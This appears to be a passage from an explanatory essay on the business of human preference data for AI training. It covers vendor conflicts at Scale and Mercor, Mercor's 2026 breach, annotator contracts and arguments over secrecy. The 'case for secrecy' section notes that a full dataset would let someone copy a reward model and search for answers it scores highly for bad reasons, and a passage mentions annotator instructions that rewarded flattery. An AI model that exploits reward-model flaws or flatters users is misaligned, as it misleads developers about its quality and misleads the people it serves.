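Old comparisons become less useful partly because new models make different mistakes. Suppose a developer's old model rambled, and annotators consistently chose its shorter answers. The new model no longer rambles but sometimes invents citations. The old comparisons contain few invented citations, so a reward model trained on them has learned little about the fault that now matters most. The developer needs people to compare the new model's answers before release, while it can still change the model.

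The vendor's annotators work with a model that the public has not seen, so the vendor may learn a good deal about it even without access to its weights.

| What the vendor handles | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Which subjects and tasks the developer is working on |
| Candidate answers | How capable the new model is, and where it fails |
| Instructions and rubrics | What the developer counts as a good answer |
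| Rejected batches | Which mistakes the developer refuses to tolerate |

A rival might gain more from the instructions than from the comparisons, because a good rubric for legal research would help with any model.

Data vendors claim not to reuse data across contracts, according to Interconnects. This promise is easier to keep for files than for what staff learn on the job. A project manager who has learned from one developer how to test a coding model will bring that knowledge to the next customer. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, presents this kind of learning as an advantage in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Mercor works for both AI laboratories and ordinary businesses, and Foody writes that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other". He may mean only the general skill that any supplier acquires, but a customer cannot easily check whether the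 vendor is also reusing the customer's own methods.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

This became a pressing concern for Scale's customers in June 2025, when Meta completed a $14.3 billion investment that gave it 49% of the company. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. The deal made Meta the largest outside owner of Scale, whose other customers included Meta's competitors Google and OpenAI.

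That month, Reuters reported that Google planned to leave Scale. Claims Journal (2025) later reported that Google and OpenAI were among the customers that had phased out work with Scale, and that OpenAI had turned to Mercor for more specialised data. Scale said publicly that it remained independent and would continue to protect its customers' data.

Customers cannot easily verify a promise of this kind. Separate servers and access logs can keep one customer's files from another, but they cannot stop a former executive from remembering what a customer asked for. Even without proof of a leak, a small risk of showing Meta an unreleased model was good reason to leave if another vendor offered similar annotators.

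The departures do not show that any customer's data reached Meta. The investment may not have been their only cause, since OpenAI had reportedly begun to reduce its work with Scale before the deal.

### Scale's suit against Mercor

Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling in San Francisco federal court in September 2025. Ling, a former head of engagement management at Scale, had joined Mercor the month before. According to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025), Scale accuses Ling of copying more than 100 customer-strategy and other confidential documents to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor. Scale also alleges that Ling met Mercor's chief executive while still working for Scale, and that Mercor hired Ling to win more business from one of Scale's large customers.

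Mercor replied that Ling had told it about old documents in a personal drive, and that it had never opened them. It said it had no interest in Scale's secrets and had offered to have Ling destroy the files, according to TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor*.

A later case in the same federal district suggests what Scale may have to prove. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a suit by Elon Musk's xAI, which had accused OpenAI of encouraging new employees to bring secrets with them. The judge held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Scale's allegations about copied documents are more specific, but if Mercor never opened the files, Scale will struggle to show that Mercor gained from them.

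The dispute is about knowledge of customers, not preference comparisons. A competing vendor can benefit from knowing what a developer wants, how much it pays and which projects come next, and the developer has no direct control over its supplier's employees who know these things.

### The Mercor breach

Developers that moved from Scale to Mercor avoided a vendor part-owned by Meta, but they still had to trust a supplier that also worked for their competitors. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys from systems that installed it. The attack hit thousands of companies, including Mercor. In June, Mercor told affected experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded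 personal data.

A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have the data and published samples. The Record reported a claim of "hundreds of gigabytes", while Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported a claim of up to four terabytes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) uses court filings and the hackers' claims to break the larger figure down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents.

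None of these categories is a preference dataset, but they could include customers' secrets, because source code and databases may contain instructions for particular projects. The published samples also appeared to include messages from Mercor's Slack workspace, where staff might discuss a customer's plans.

Mercor (2026) published its own findings in June. The table sets them beside the accounts of hackers, plaintiffs and the press.

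| Whose data | Claims by others | Mercor's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators and applicants | Names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, including some customers; interview recordings; identity documents | Sensitive data of "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
| Customers | Possibly labelling protocols, criteria for selecting data, and training strategies | "Very limited" impact, because many customers use their own platforms |
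| Mercor | Source code and Slack messages | No employee data affected |

The claims in the first row conflict less than they seem to. Forty thousand people would be 0.8% of five million, so both sides could be right about the number, though the breach would still be serious for those 40,000.

The second row is harder to settle. A customer that runs comparisons on its own platform keeps most of its prompts and answers off the vendor's servers, but "many" customers does not mean all of them, and information can also leave the platform in other ways. Plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed screenshots of contractors' computers. A screenshot taken during a comparison could show the customer's prompt, both answers and part of the instructions, along with the annotator's own open windows, so one file could contain both a person's private information and a developer's trade secrets. Mercor said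 that it had given each customer its own specific findings, but outsiders have only the general statement.

After the breach, Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely and later ended it following a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects. Mercor stated in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months, which can be true only if Mercor no longer counted Meta as a frontier lab.

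Contractors had filed at least seven class actions against Mercor by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Beyond the security claims, plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, and that it used recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law. According to ClaimsHero, a law firm looking for clients among the contractors, their agreement contains an arbitration clause, which may keep many of them out of court. Arbitration is usually private, so it would reveal less than a trial about how Mercor handles data.

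The breach did little visible damage to Mercor's business. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. In November Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. Customers may have concluded that they had lost little, or they may have had nowhere better to find so many specialists.

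Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and is looking for clients there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. If it signs Chinese developers, American and Chinese competitors could depend on the same company to keep their plans secret from each other.

### What annotators sign

Before a vendor can sell comparisons, it needs rights from the annotators who make them. In the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in what an employee writes for the job, but independent contractors own what they write unless they sign it away. Vendors therefore typically require annotators to assign all rights in their work. Copyright probably does not protect a bare choice between two answers, so the assignment matters mainly for prompts, written explanations, rubrics and model answers, which may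 have taken an annotator hours of professional thought.

Confidentiality clauses restrict more than copyright does. They can cover the customer's identity, the instructions, the answers on the screen and the choice between them. A doctor who writes a rubric for judging advice about chest pain and assigns the rights to it generally cannot sell the same rubric to a second vendor. The doctor can still use the medical knowledge behind it and could write a different rubric, although it may be unclear whether the new one is different enough. If the confidentiality clause is broad, even describing the project to a colleague may breach it.

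US federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, whatever their contracts say. It does not similarly protect an annotator who tells a researcher that the instructions rewarded flattery, a practice that may be unwise without being illegal. This is one reason the public learned about OpenAI's Project Lily from leaked documents and unnamed contractors.

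An annotator's employment status also affects who controls the data. Annotators have sued Scale and another vendor, Surge AI, claiming that the companies wrongly treated them as contractors. If they were employees, the vendor would normally own the copyright in their work without an assignment. But they would also have the right to discuss their pay and conditions with one another, which federal labour law gives to most private-sector employees but not to contractors. They could not publish a customer's prompts in either case.

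### When the work belongs to a former employer

An annotator can assign only the rights they hold. Plaintiffs in one of the Mercor suits allege that clients' models were trained on material that other companies may own. A vendor could have this problem if it buys professionals' past work, which is attractive because it shows how people do a job outside a test.

Suppose a former consultant sells a vendor ten reports from an old job, and annotators compare a model's attempts with them. The former employer probably owns the copyright in the reports, and its clients may own the confidential figures they contain, so the consultant probably had no right to sell the reports. The vendor cannot discover this by reading them, and the developer is even less likely to, because it sees only the finished dataset. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this legal opacity and point out that ownership can remain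 uncertain even after an investigation.

Asking the consultant to promise that they own the material shifts the blame to them, but their former employer may still object after training. The developer could then delete the reports but could not easily remove their influence from the model. Paying the consultant to write a new example from general experience is safer, but it costs more and the result may be less realistic.

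### The case for secrecy

One legitimate reason for developers and vendors to keep preference data private is to protect their investment. A dataset that costs $500,000 to make costs almost nothing to copy, so a competitor could wait for its release and save the full amount. If every developer waited, nobody would pay to produce the data.

This reason weakens as the comparisons go out of date, so releasing them a year or two later would give away much less. The reason is stronger for instructions and rubrics, which stay useful for longer. Yet OpenAI published the instructions it gave InstructGPT's annotators and still became the market leader.

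Security is another reason to withhold preference data. Someone with the full dataset could train a copy of the reward model and search for answers that it scores highly for bad reasons. Datasets about weapons or fraud may contain dangerous details, and conversations may identify the people in them. These risks justify withholding some records, but they apply much less to comparisons of summaries or travel advice. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset includes attempts to provoke harmful answers.

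The last reason for withholding this material is competition between developers, which can benefit the public if it leads to better models. But a developer that cites competition has already shown the material to a vendor that works for its rivals, and to hundreds or thousands of contractors. Withholding it from an independent auditor who signs the same confidentiality agreement adds very little protection.

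### What researchers lose

Outside researchers have found most of the biases described earlier by examining a few public datasets. They can't examine the ratings behind the GPT-4o update, or find out whether InstructGPT's successors inherited a political lean from their annotators.

No current open model has fully documented human preference data, so researchers still use old datasets, whose answers came from models far weaker than today's. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are more recent, but researchers cannot tell from one company's data how much results depend on the vendor, the instructions or the annotators. An experiment on HH-RLHF can show that a bias exists, but not how strong it is in the data Anthropic buys now.

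The gap also leads many smaller teams to leave out human data altogether and use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model. This saves money, but the teams also adopt the biases of a grader that they did not choose and cannot trace to any group of people.

Publishing the final comparisons would not close this gap. A vendor's dataset contains only what is left after calibration, during which the developer has discarded batches and may have dropped annotators. Those annotators may have been careless or may have held a minority view, and a researcher cannot tell which from the remaining records. To find out, the researcher needs the instructions, the reasons for rejection and at least a sample of the rejected work.

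A developer could release much of this without giving away its models. At launch it could publish the general instructions, the number of annotators and their broad backgrounds, the agreement rate, and the share of work it rejected. It could let auditors examine the comparisons under the same confidentiality terms as the vendor's staff, and release the harmless ones once the model is out of date. It would have to negotiate these rights before signing the vendor's contract, because the default terms may forbid all of it.
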